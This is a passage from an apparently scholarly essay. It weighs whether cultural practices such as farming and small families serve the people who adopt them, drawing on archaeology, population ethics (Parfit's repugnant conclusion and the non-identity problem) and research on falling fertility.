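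Chandler and Lalonde repeated the comparison for 1993 to 2000 and again found lower rates in communities with more of the signs. *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007), which they wrote with Darcy Hallett, reported a youth suicide rate of about 13 per 100,000 in communities where at least half the people could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language, compared with about 97 in other communities.

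These differences are very large, but the communities are small and suicides are rare even where the rate is high. If a village has 100 young people and an annual rate of 100 per 100,000, we would expect half a suicide in five years. By chance alone, about 61 percent of such villages would have none, so the number of communities without a suicide is weak evidence by itself. The comparison between groups of communities is stronger evidence because it combines many villages, but only a few had all six signs, and one or two deaths among them would have raised their rate well above zero.

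The studies also can't establish what caused the differences. A community with capable leaders, steady incomes and little family violence may find it easier to take over its school, and its young people may be at lower risk for the same reasons. Deaths could affect the signs too, since a village that has lost several teenagers may have little energy left for a land claim. Because the data describe communities, they don't show that the young people who died had the weakest ties to their culture. Following the same communities before and after they gained control of their services would help separate these explanations.

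Even if the signs protect young people, cultural survival may not be the reason. Most of the six measure control over local institutions, and a community could run its own school entirely in English, or its own fire service with no connection to tradition. Self-government might protect young people by giving them reason to think their community has a future, whether or not it keeps its old customs. The language study comes closer to measuring culture itself, but communities that kept their language may also have suffered less from residential schools. The Canadian government sent Indigenous children to these schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages.

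## Whose benefit should count?

The Santa Clara Pueblo's membership rule may have helped the tribe govern itself, but it left Julia Martinez's children without a vote or a right to her home. People who agree to judge such a rule by welfare can still reach opposite verdicts because they count different people. They might count everyone alive now, only the worst-off, a family's descendants, the group as a body, outsiders the group affects, or people not yet born.

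Farming seems to be an unusually clear case of a practice that served later generations better than many of the people who first adopted it. It began about 12,000 years ago and spread partly because people learned from one another how to plant, store and grind grain. It now feeds almost everyone alive, but many of the first farmers seem to have been smaller and sicker than the foragers before them.

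### An hour's work in the field

Farming was probably not an easier way to get food than foraging, though that is the obvious explanation for it. The economist Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that cereal farming returned about 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging about 1,662, so farmers got roughly three-fifths as much. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers with only hand tools, and counted the time spent processing grain and growing both seed for the next crop and food later lost in storage.

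Recent peoples are an imperfect guide to the distant past, but most of the known biases favour farming. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, and farming societies had pushed most foragers off the richest land. The foraging estimates are a bigger weakness because they are few and vary widely. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time according to one of Bowles's statistical tests, but about 8 percent of the time according to another.

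A forager could still gain by planting a little. Suppose her best wild foods yield 2,500 kilocalories an hour and her worst yield 700. A garden that yields 1,000 is a better use of the hours she would have spent on the worst foods. Once her family lives mainly on grain, though, it gathers only the best wild foods, and giving those up would be a loss. This explains why many peoples kept small gardens for a very long time, but not why some became full-time farmers.

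Bowles suggests that farming suited a few groups in favourable places, which then outgrew their neighbours. Settled families found children easier to raise, and people with grain and livestock to protect had more reason to invest in weapons. Farming could therefore spread even if it made people work harder for their food.

A culture can serve its carriers well and still do more harm than good, because its neighbours may suffer. According to *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal*, hunter-gatherer populations have been dying out since farming began, though some groups survived by settling down. If we ask only whether farming served the people who practised it, we leave out a family whom farmers drove from a river valley, even though we would count the same family if the farmers had captured it and taught it to plant.

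### Shorter people, and more of them

Children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough record of childhood health. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter where they took up farming, although a few found no change or a small increase. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found stunted growth, followed by a recovery that took 6,000 years. Teeth provide similar evidence. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* reports that the frequency of enamel defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40 to 70 percent when farming arrived.

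Meanwhile, populations grew. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared the share of young people's skeletons in cemeteries, a sign of the birth rate, with the number of radiocarbon dates from each period. Both measures pointed to faster growth after farming began. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which early farming populations grew by 1 to 2 percent a year until deaths, especially of infants, caught up with births.

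Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, suggest why people became more numerous as their health declined. A body has limited energy to divide among growth, upkeep, reproduction and defence against disease. Farming supplied more energy overall, but from a narrower diet, and settled life exposed people to more infections. Wells and Stock argue that these conditions favoured putting more energy into immunity and childbearing and less into growth and upkeep. If they are right, farming could have raised a woman's genetic fitness while leaving her shorter and in worse health.

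Several findings complicate this story of decline:

- People in many regions were already getting smaller before they farmed, as *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* points out.
- Part of the fall in Europe was genetic. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers had genes for greater height than the early farmers did. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, considered genes and skeletons together and still found signs of poorer health among early European farmers.
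- Some food producers grew larger. Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023) describes a comparison of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people became taller and heavier in regions where many had evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.
- Rapid population growth was not unique to farmers. *A model of long-term population growth* reports long periods of it on nearly every continent, whatever people lived on.

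Marks on bones are also hard to interpret, because they take time to form. A child who dies within days of falling ill leaves unmarked bones, while a tougher child who survives the same illness may carry its marks for life. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons, a problem that archaeologists call the osteological paradox. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, complain that many researchers mention the paradox and then carry on as before.

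Researchers can test some of these marks in living people. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) examined skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults in the Bolivian Amazon for small holes that archaeologists have long linked to anaemia. Adults with the holes were no more anaemic than others. But those with holes in the roof of the eye socket had weaker immune systems by several measures and a higher risk of tuberculosis, so that mark may still be a useful sign of poor health.

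We can reasonably conclude that early farming harmed health in many places, but not that it did so everywhere. Foragers' lives were hard too. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts their life expectancy at only 20 to 40 years.

### A hundred foragers or a thousand farmers

A population that grows by 1 percent a year becomes ten times as large in about 230 years. Suppose that 100 foragers, each with a welfare of 6, give way to 1,000 farmers, each with a welfare of 4, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Average welfare falls from 6 to 4, but total welfare rises from 600 to 4,000. Farming has made things worse or much better, depending on whether we care about the average or the total.

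Derek Parfit made this choice a central problem of moral philosophy in *Reasons and Persons*. Judging by average welfare has strange results, though it seems natural. If everyone else has a welfare of 6, the birth of a child who will have a welfare of 5.5 counts as making things worse, even if she enjoys her life and harms nobody. Adding people at −9 to a population in torment at −10 counts as making things better.

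Judging by total welfare avoids both results but leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A million people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a total of 10,000, which is higher than the total for either the foragers or the farmers. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) quotes Parfit's statement of the problem: for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are "barely worth living".

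One way to avoid this is to count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a critical level, *c*. The value of a population is then

number of people × (average welfare − *c*).

The theory ranks the 1,000 farmers above the 100 foragers only if *c* is below about 3.8. If *c* is 5, the farmers' lives count as −1,000 in total, although every one of them is worth living. Ten people in torment at −10 each count as only −150, so the theory ranks their world above the farmers'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this result the sadistic conclusion.

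The formula's result also depends heavily on where zero is. If lives rated 3.8 on a survey scale from 0 to 10 were only just worth living, the farmers would have a slightly lower total than the foragers. We can't work out from happiness surveys or skeletons where a life becomes worth living.

Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that we should accept the repugnant conclusion. In one of his arguments, the welfare of the 100 foragers first rises from 6 to 6.1, and 900 people with a welfare of 1 are added. This seems like an improvement, because nobody is worse off and the new people have lives worth living. Then everyone's welfare is set to 1.6. This also looks like an improvement, because it raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. If both steps are improvements, 1,000 people at 1.6 are better than 100 at 6, and similar steps lead to vast numbers of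 people with hardly any welfare. Huemer thinks the intuition against this conclusion is unreliable, because few of us can picture the difference between a million lives and a billion.

The original 100 might reasonably object to the second step, in which they fall from 6.1 to 1.6. But anyone who treats their objection as decisive has to explain why the 900 should stay at 1. Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that, according to formal proofs, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires rejecting some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for theories that add up happiness.

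Other philosophers refuse to compare populations as wholes. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson said we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On this view, the 900 additional farmers do not count in favour of farming, but it is also hard to say that farming was bad for them.

### People who owe their lives to a custom

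A farmer born 300 years after her ancestors first planted grain might wish they had kept foraging, but her case raises the non-identity problem. If they had kept foraging, her parents would almost certainly never have met. Even a short delay in conception would probably have produced a different child. If her life is worth living, farming has given her a life with hard work and bad teeth instead of no life at all, so it doesn't seem to have made her worse off.

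Parfit's main example is a community that uses up its natural resources. Its members and their descendants live slightly better for two centuries, but later generations live much worse. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so after enough time none of the same people would exist. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the community did nothing wrong by using up the resources.

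Cultures affect who is born at least as much as resource policies do, because customs influence whom people marry, at what age, and how long they wait between children. If a woman's parents married because her mother had bound feet, she can't easily say that the custom left her worse off overall, since without it she wouldn't have been born. But she can say that binding her own feet did, because she already existed when her mother bound them. The non-identity problem applies to effects that began before a person's conception, such as exhausted soil or a custom that caused her parents to marry. People who went through foot-binding or genital cutting can therefore still criticize what was done to them.

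Some philosophers accept that choices of Parfit's kind wrong nobody. David Boonin thinks we resist this because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something, and we forget that these cases are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that many people keep the difference in mind and still think using up the resources is wrong.

Parfit responded by giving up the idea that bad outcomes must be bad for someone. We can then say that 1,000 farmers with a welfare of 5 would be better than a different 1,000 with a welfare of 4. This is enough to criticise a culture when the number of people stays the same, but when the number changes we must again choose between average and total welfare. That choice also matters for falling birth rates.

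Elizabeth Harman instead argues that a choice harms people if it causes them pain, disease or early death, even if it doesn't make them worse off than they would have been. On this view, a farmer could complain about the infections that came with village life. But every way of life brings its members some pain, so every culture would harm everyone it helped to bring into existence. We would still need a way to tell which cultures serve people well.

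Melinda Roberts thinks the problem rests on a mistake about probability. Before a choice, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of being born, whatever people decide. If that chance is about the same either way, the option that would give the person a better life also gives a higher expected welfare. Her reply works less well for farming, because a possible person has roughly ten times the chance of being born in a valley that supports ten times as many people. If *p* is the chance of being born among the foragers, and not being born counts as zero, expected welfare is 6*p* with foraging and 40*p* with farming, so farming again comes out ahead because it supports more people.

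Another reply is to compare roles instead of individuals. "The people of the valley" may be worse off than the people of the valley would otherwise have been, whoever they are. This is what we ordinarily mean when we say that a country's people live better than they did a century ago. Parfit objected that such a comparison doesn't explain what is bad about the outcome for any particular person. The objection is serious if someone seeks compensation for a wrong, but less so if we only want to compare two ways of life.

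The difference matters for the descendants of people whose land farmers or colonists took. These descendants may exist only because the land was taken, so it is hard to argue that the loss left them worse off. But their ancestors were still victims, and a government that refuses to return land today may be harming descendants who already exist.

### Conflicts an average can hide

The 1,000 farmers need not all have a welfare of 4. Suppose 100 of them own the land and have a welfare of 7.6, while the other 900 work it and have 3.6. The average is still 4, but the owners live better than the foragers did. If the owners also decide what the village does and teaches its children, the village may go on praising a way of life that serves one member in ten.

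Differences of rank grew after farming began. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes increasing hierarchy, control over natural resources and armed conflict as populations became denser. A stored harvest is easier to tax or steal than a forager's next meal, so even an abundant crop may do little for the people who grow it.

Farming also affected women and men differently. According to Wells and Stock, populations grew mainly because women had babies closer together, not because fewer people died. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who still combine foraging with some farming, *Demography of grandmothering* reports fertility rates of 7.7 for settled mothers, who farm more, and 6.6 for mobile ones, who forage more. Each surviving child adds as much to the father's genetic fitness as to the mother's, but only the mother goes through the pregnancy and risks dying in childbirth.

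Daily work can be just as unequal. Bowles notes that processing grain sometimes took at least half of the time people spent on farming. If the women of a household did all the grinding, an estimate of the household's food per hour of work would not show how much of that work fell on them.

Children had their own losses. According to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, they generally start work earlier in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers. Parents who gain from a child's labour may count it among the advantages of a large family. Children who die young are even easier to leave out. Average adult health would improve if sickly infants died instead of growing up in poor health, although nobody's life would have become better.

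One response is to judge a culture by its worst-off members. In the invented example, the lowest welfare falls from 6 to 3.6, so farming fails this test. The test prevents the owners' comfort from hiding the workers' poverty. But farming would also fail if it had raised 999 people to 9 and left one at 5.9, which is hard to accept. A more plausible rule gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. People would still have to agree on how much extra weight.

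The worst-off may be hard to identify. A landowner's wife might eat better than a labourer but have less control over her life, and a labourer's daughter might be worse off than both. An observer who compares only rich and poor, or only men and women, can miss the daughter.

### Can a family line be better off?

A practice can help a lineage grow without making anyone better off. Evolutionary biologists might say that farming benefited the first farmers' lineages, meaning that those farmers left more descendants, and this can help explain why farming spread. But a lineage can't feel pleasure or pain apart from its members, so if all of them live worse than their ancestors did, nobody has benefited.

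People can care about their lineage, though. A farmer who badly wants grandchildren may accept a hard life to have them, and his family's growth then benefits him because it fulfils one of his main aims. His daughter may not share that aim, and the benefit to him doesn't compensate her for a tenth pregnancy. Treating the family as a single beneficiary would hide the conflict between them.

Organised groups are a harder case, because they can make decisions, own land and keep promises after every original member has died. We can sensibly say that losing its land harms a tribe. Most of that harm is to people, as members lose their homes and later members grow up without a place to govern themselves. Once we have counted all of those losses, including members' grief at the end of something they loved, it is hard to see what further harm the tribe itself could suffer, since it has no experiences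 and no life of its own to go well or badly.

Having a purpose seems to be enough for a group to succeed or fail, but not for it to have welfare. A defender of group interests could argue that a tribe has purposes that no single member has, such as keeping a treaty for centuries, and that defeating those purposes is bad for the tribe. But an army has purposes too, and we don't usually think its defeat is bad for anyone except the people involved.

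Groups keep their rights on this view, since the Santa Clara Pueblo's claim to govern itself never depended on the tribe having a welfare of its own. But the claim that a custom is "good for the group" is incomplete. Anyone who makes it should be able to say who gains, who loses, and whether those who gain include anyone besides the group's leaders.

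## Why did small families spread, and did they cost people descendants?

Farming seems to have led women to have more children. Over the past 200 years, women have come to have fewer, in societies with very different religions, languages and economies. In more than half of all countries, women now have about two children or fewer on average, although many families could afford to raise more. This looks like a failure by the standard of genetic fitness, and evolutionary theorists have several competing explanations.

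### How far birth rates have fallen

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until births fall too. People with small families don't necessarily leave fewer descendants than their ancestors did. A woman who had six children and lost four raised as many as a woman today who has two and loses neither. The puzzle is why the woman today has only two when she could probably raise six.

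The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the current birth rate for each age. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world rate at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. Some countries have changed much faster. Iran's rate fell from 6.3 in 1985, according to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, to about 1.35 in 2025. When fertility falls in some countries, others tend to follow. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal and Fernández-Villaverde, 2024) reproduces the timing of past transitions with a model in which new technology spreads outwards from Great Britain and parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate them.

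In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated in *Terra Incognita* that humanity was probably having too few children to replace itself for the first time. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* puts the 2026 fertility rate at 2.19 children per woman at most, while the United Nations' central projection is 2.23. The replacement rate is usually given as 2.1, which suits countries where few children die. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick calculate that the rate for the whole world is about 2.2.

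Nobody can be sure of the year, because the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child and the errors in the data may be larger. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites a study of 194 countries in which birth registration was only 77 percent complete. Fernández-Villaverde gave 2023 as the likely year in an earlier interview, Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The date matters little, because at a rate of 2.19 children per woman each generation would be only about half a percent smaller than the one before. At Thailand's 2025 rate of 0.87, each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the last.

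The forecasts differ more. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Both forecasts include decades of growth because past high fertility left many young people who have yet to have children. They differ mainly in how far birth rates are projected to fall. Recent figures favour the lower forecast, since 37 countries recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the United Nations had projected.

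### Old drives and expensive children

Evolutionary psychologists who trace maladaptive behaviour to changed surroundings can point to contraception. People's desires for sex and status used to produce children whether or not anyone was aiming for a particular number, but contraception lets people have sex without having children. If this were the whole explanation, birth rates should have stayed high until effective contraceptives arrived. But Colleran points out that withdrawal played a critical part in many fertility declines, and that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users. People can use contraception to space births as well as to stop having children.

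Evidence on timing is mixed too. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a shared component and a trend for each country. The shared component peaked in 1978, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) tentatively links to the delayed effect of birth control. But today's decline comes from the national trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

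Another explanation is that children have become more expensive to raise well. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people have always invested in their children's skills, but that modern employers keep paying more for extra education, almost without limit. A farmer's sixth child can help by herding goats, but one who needs 15 years of schooling takes money and time from the other five. Ruth Mace makes a related argument about societies where young people need land or livestock to marry, because parents with many children can leave each one only a small share.

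This account predicts that children from smaller families will do better at school and earn more, as many studies have found. It also predicts that family size will fall most among wealthy and educated parents, who give up the most income to raise children and have the most to spend on each one. That fits the start of Europe's fertility decline, but it fits recent declines less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that these were concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Poor parents may now also expect their children to need long schooling, but the theory then has to explain why their expectations changed.

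Falling child mortality can explain part of the change even if attitudes to children stayed the same. Suppose a couple wants to be 95 percent sure that at least two children survive. If each child has a one in three chance of dying, they need five births. If the chance is one in a hundred, two are enough. This reasoning explains a fall to about two children, but not a fall to one.

### Copying successful people

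Boyd and Richerson explain small families with their idea that a trait can spread through influential people even if it leaves them with fewer children. Far fewer people can run companies than can become parents, so those who reach the top have often had fewer children in order to get there. Their admirers may copy the long education and late marriage that came with success, and end up with small families without deciding that small families are good.

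Several models show how schooling could speed the spread of small families. Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that parents pass on a slight preference for education, and that a well-educated population learns more from teachers and other non-parents. A preference for small families can then spread along with education. Jeremy Kendal and colleagues found that this preference could spread even against strong natural selection if people learned a lot from their peers and felt little pressure to conform to the old norm. When Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues added contact between groups, less educated communities took up small families from their neighbours sooner than they would have on their own.

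These models predict that small families will begin among educated people and then spread to groups at progressively lower levels of development, especially those that share a language or religion with earlier adopters. The historical record broadly fits this pattern, as do recent declines in family size among poorer women. The models also predict that communities with little outside contact will keep having large families. Colleran gives the example of Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, who still do so in a country where most families are small.

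However, the models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they are better at explaining how small families spread than why anyone first had them.

Field studies have found mixed evidence of social learning. In rural Poland, where the transition was well advanced, research found strong effects of community education and social networks. Evidence of social learning has been harder to find where the decline is just beginning, as in rural Ethiopia. Colleran suggests that few people there use contraception because they may be conforming to the old norm. That could be right, but a theory that can explain both the presence and the absence of copying needs other tests. For instance, researchers could follow the same villages over time and check whether women change their plans after their friends do.

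### Relatives and rival countries

Lesley Newson and colleagues think that family size depends more on whom people talk to than on whom they admire. A woman's mother, unlike her coworkers, has a genetic interest in her having children. If people encourage relatives to have children even slightly more than others, a community where most conversations are between relatives can keep a norm of large families. As migration, schools and paid work bring people into more contact with non-relatives, the norm weakens a little in each generation.

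Newson's team tested the first step with role-play studies, which supported the idea that people favour childbearing more when advising a relative. But advice in a role-play may differ from what a mother tells her daughter over many years. Relatives also have conflicting interests. A grandmother who would have to look after the baby may prefer a longer gap between births. Colleran reports that the effects of relatives on fertility vary widely. The theory would be stronger if it predicted which relatives encourage births and when.

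Small families may also have spread because they help whole societies compete. When birth rates fall, a country has more workers per child for a few decades, which can speed up economic growth. Richer countries may then attract migrants, and other countries may copy their schools and customs. Having fewer children could therefore lower each person's genetic fitness but still help the society's way of life spread.

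Some evidence supports the economic steps. Low fertility has helped countries become richer, and international trade seems to reduce birth rates. But nobody has established that the benefits to groups are large enough to make up for the births that individuals forgo. The process would also have to work mainly through imitation and migration, because the New Guinea estimate suggests that customs spread much too slowly through the destruction of rival groups to explain a change that took 200 years. And countries can't all make up for low fertility with immigrants once the whole world is below replacement.

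### Why the causes are hard to separate

All these explanations predict that educated women will have fewer children. An educated woman gives up higher wages if she stays at home, and she will probably want a long education for her children too. She has also spent years among teachers and classmates instead of relatives. A correlation between schooling and family size therefore can't show which explanation is right.

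Colleran proposes asking separately why low fertility begins, how it spreads and what maintains it, which makes the explanations easier to combine. For example, rising costs might lead the first parents to have fewer children, and people whose costs had barely changed might then copy them. The economists Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi also conclude that no single factor explains every transition, or even the whole course of one.

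The most recent declines to far below two children per woman may need a different explanation from the earlier fall from six to two. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Its government has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. The rate might have fallen further without such payments, but they have clearly not stopped the decline. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) emphasise shifting priorities, as people have more options for a meaningful life without children. Hannusch and Yum (2026) review theories based on disagreements between spouses, norms about raising children, and labour markets.

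In the extracts from *Terra Incognita* in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are unsure why birth rates have fallen. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it, and that rising house prices have an ambiguous effect because they make owners richer and renters poorer. That leaves changes in preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". More speculatively, they suggest that the cause is "modernity itself". Large organisations and formal credentials make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and women's position outside the home has changed faster than men's position inside it. This would account for declines in both rich and poor countries. But modernity involves so many changes that the idea will be hard to test until somebody specifies which of them matters most.

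They also argue that very low fertility takes only a small change in behaviour, because people can only have whole numbers of children. Suppose that among 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, an average of 1.8. If half of the women each had one child fewer, the average would fall to 1.3. That may be a modest change for each woman, but a large share of the society would have to make it.

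### Fourteen thousand Swedes and their descendants

Some evolutionary theorists think that children from small families do better and so eventually leave more descendants. Kaplan disagrees, arguing that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children. Now that nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, he thinks the same striving makes children richer without producing more descendants.

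Comparing a couple who have two children with a couple who have four shows what the first view requires. The smaller family produces more grandchildren only if each of its children has more than twice as many children as each child in the larger one. If the advantage appears later, it has to be big enough to make up for all the generations in between.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested both views with unusually complete Swedish records. They started with almost everyone born at Uppsala University Hospital from 1915 to 1929, then excluded emigrants and people they could not trace, which left 13,672 people. They knew the size and social class of the families these people grew up in and followed their descendants to the end of 2009.

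Children from small families did better in school and work. The researchers compared families of one or two children with families of seven or more, allowing for social class and circumstances at birth. Children from the small families were 0.33 standard deviations higher in school marks, 0.96 higher on a comparable measure of university entry, and 0.21 higher in family income. If marks follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 puts the average child from a small family ahead of about 63 percent of children from very large ones.

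Having few siblings helped most in families that were already well off. The state covered basic schooling for everyone, but wealthier parents may have been able to pay for extras such as private tuition, and to spend more on each child when they had fewer. The advantages shrank with each generation but still reached the original parents' great-grandchildren. The number of children the original parents had accounted for 2.0 percent of the differences in education among their children, 1.1 percent among their grandchildren and 0.3 percent among their great-grandchildren.

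The extra schooling and income did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people whose ancestors had small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also found that cohort members who had more children themselves had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. This relationship was almost linear and did not flatten even for the largest families, so there was no sign of an ideal medium size. The cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have given them the most descendants.

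Many of the youngest descendants had not finished having children by 2009, so the researchers also estimated each cohort member's long-term genetic fitness as

sum of *r* × *v* over all descendants.

Here *r* is the share of the cohort member's genes that a descendant carries on average, which is 0.5 for a child and 0.25 for a grandchild, and *v* is the number of further children the descendant can expect at current Swedish rates. A grandson who can expect 1.6 more children adds 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A daughter of 60 adds nothing directly, because her contribution already appears in her own children and grandchildren. A cohort member's number of children predicted 71 percent of the variation in this measure, so counting children is a reasonable proxy for long-term fitness in research on modern societies like this one.

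One result gives limited support to the idea that higher status leads to more descendants. Cohort members from higher social classes had more children than those from lower ones, especially if they were men or came from small families. This was largely because so many men from poorer backgrounds had no children. But the advantage disappeared in the next generation.

By 2009, lower-class cohort members had more great-grandchildren, but mainly because their family lines had children at younger ages. Goodman and colleagues warn against treating this as a fitness advantage. If each generation is smaller than the last, a family line that reproduces sooner also shrinks sooner.

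The study compares families within one society, which is the right comparison for asking whether a couple would have left more descendants by having another child. It doesn't establish how many descendants Swedes would have had if all of them had kept having large families, since crowded schools and scarcer jobs might have changed the results. Sweden also has an unusually generous welfare state, which may protect children with many siblings. And a small, wealthy family line might still end up with more descendants after some future crisis. Theorists have tried to model this, but Colleran reports that conditions in which such lines leave more descendants have proved extremely difficult to find.

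Kaplan and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from a study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Goodman and colleagues cite it among several studies in which small families improved children's education or wealth but not their survival or fertility. The New Mexico sample was less representative than the Swedish one and covered fewer generations, but similar results from two such different places make it less likely that the Swedish finding was specific to one place.

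### When moderate fertility paid

In harsher conditions, having fewer children could leave a couple with more descendants. The economists Oded Galor and Marc Klemp studied genealogical records of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Couples there rarely limited births deliberately, so the economists used the time between marriage and first birth as a sign of how easily a couple conceived. The couples who conceived most easily had the most children, but those who conceived with moderate ease had the most descendants after several generations. Their children were more likely to marry and to be able to read.

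This is good evidence that a trade-off between the number of children and their prospects can affect fitness. It doesn't show that a family of one or two would have done well in colonial Quebec, where even moderately fecund couples often had large families. The advantage of moderate fecundity also depended on children who were poorly provided for failing to marry or raise families. That happened much less often in twentieth-century Sweden, so parents who had fewer children also had fewer descendants, and later generations made up little of the difference.

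Small families in modern Sweden were therefore maladaptive in the biologist's sense. They could have been adaptive in a society where a third or fourth child seriously reduced the others' chances. Most of the world now has low child mortality, as Sweden did, but the multigenerational evidence comes from only a few places, so the result may not hold everywhere.

### Can low fertility last?

If people with large families leave more descendants, and the descendants keep the habit, large families should become common again. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have *F* surviving children each, other women have *f*, and a share *k* of the group's children keep its habits while the rest adopt small families. If outsiders rarely join and the group is still small, its share of the population grows when

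*k* × *F* > *f*.

With *F* at 6 and *f* at 1.5, the group's share of the population grows if more than a quarter of its children stay. If all of them stay, a group that starts at 2 percent of the population becomes a majority in three generations. If half leave, it reaches about 11 percent in that time and eventually levels off at a third. The average woman would then have three children, and the population would be growing again. These numbers are invented, but losses of up to half are within the range that researchers reported for some Amish churches in the *Yoder* case.

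Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this problem more fully in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). They distinguished the preferences people inherit from the way they end up living, and started the model with 80 percent of people preferring low fertility. As Colleran explains, small families spread at first. But if children closely followed their parents, the families that resisted the change had more children, who resisted it too, and high fertility eventually took over.

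In a second version, people could have several preferences that affected fertility, and children copied their parents less closely. Low fertility could then persist, but only if new ways of life that favoured small families kept appearing, because each one draws away the children who are most open to it and leaves behind those who are not. For example, half of a farming community's daughters might leave for careers in the city. The other half would raise daughters who care less about the city, so fertility would stay low only if some other way of life with small families appealed to them.

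So far there is little sign that fertility is recovering. In 2016, Colleran noted a recent rise in the most developed countries, but Kearney and Levine report that fertility in high-income countries has since fallen to record lows. Some of that fall could come from women having children later, which temporarily lowers the total fertility rate even if they end up having just as many. Geruso and Spears therefore looked at how many children women born in the same years had over their lifetimes. They found no rebound in places where this number had fallen low, and they think low fertility is likely to persist.

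Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound, as women who postponed births have them later. They guess that the fertility rate will be near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. These guesses could hold for decades even if Kolk and colleagues are right that low fertility needs constant innovation, because a small group takes several generations to change a national average. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick list a shift in the make-up of the population among the things that could prove them wrong.

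## Are people better or worse off for having small families?

Small families left the Swedes with fewer descendants, but few people choose their family size with that in mind. They are more likely to care about their health, their time, their children's prospects and whether they have the family they wanted. By some of these measures small families have been good for people, though part of the improvement came from other changes that happened at the same time.

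### Control over births

The American Economic Association's *Low Fertility* notes that fertility has fallen to record lows while human development has advanced. It is hard to tell which caused which. The United Nations Population Fund's report *The real fertility crisis* (2025) describes three generations of a family in Bihar, India. Saraswati Devi married at 16 and had five sons. She knew nothing about contraceptives, and her mother-in-law insisted that she keep having children. Her daughter-in-law Anita knew about contraceptives but had six children because her husband and mother-in-law wanted more, especially a son. Anita's daughter Pooja finished university, married at 22 and plans to stop at two. Pooja has far more opportunities than her grandmother had, but her small family can't explain her degree, which she earned before she had any children.

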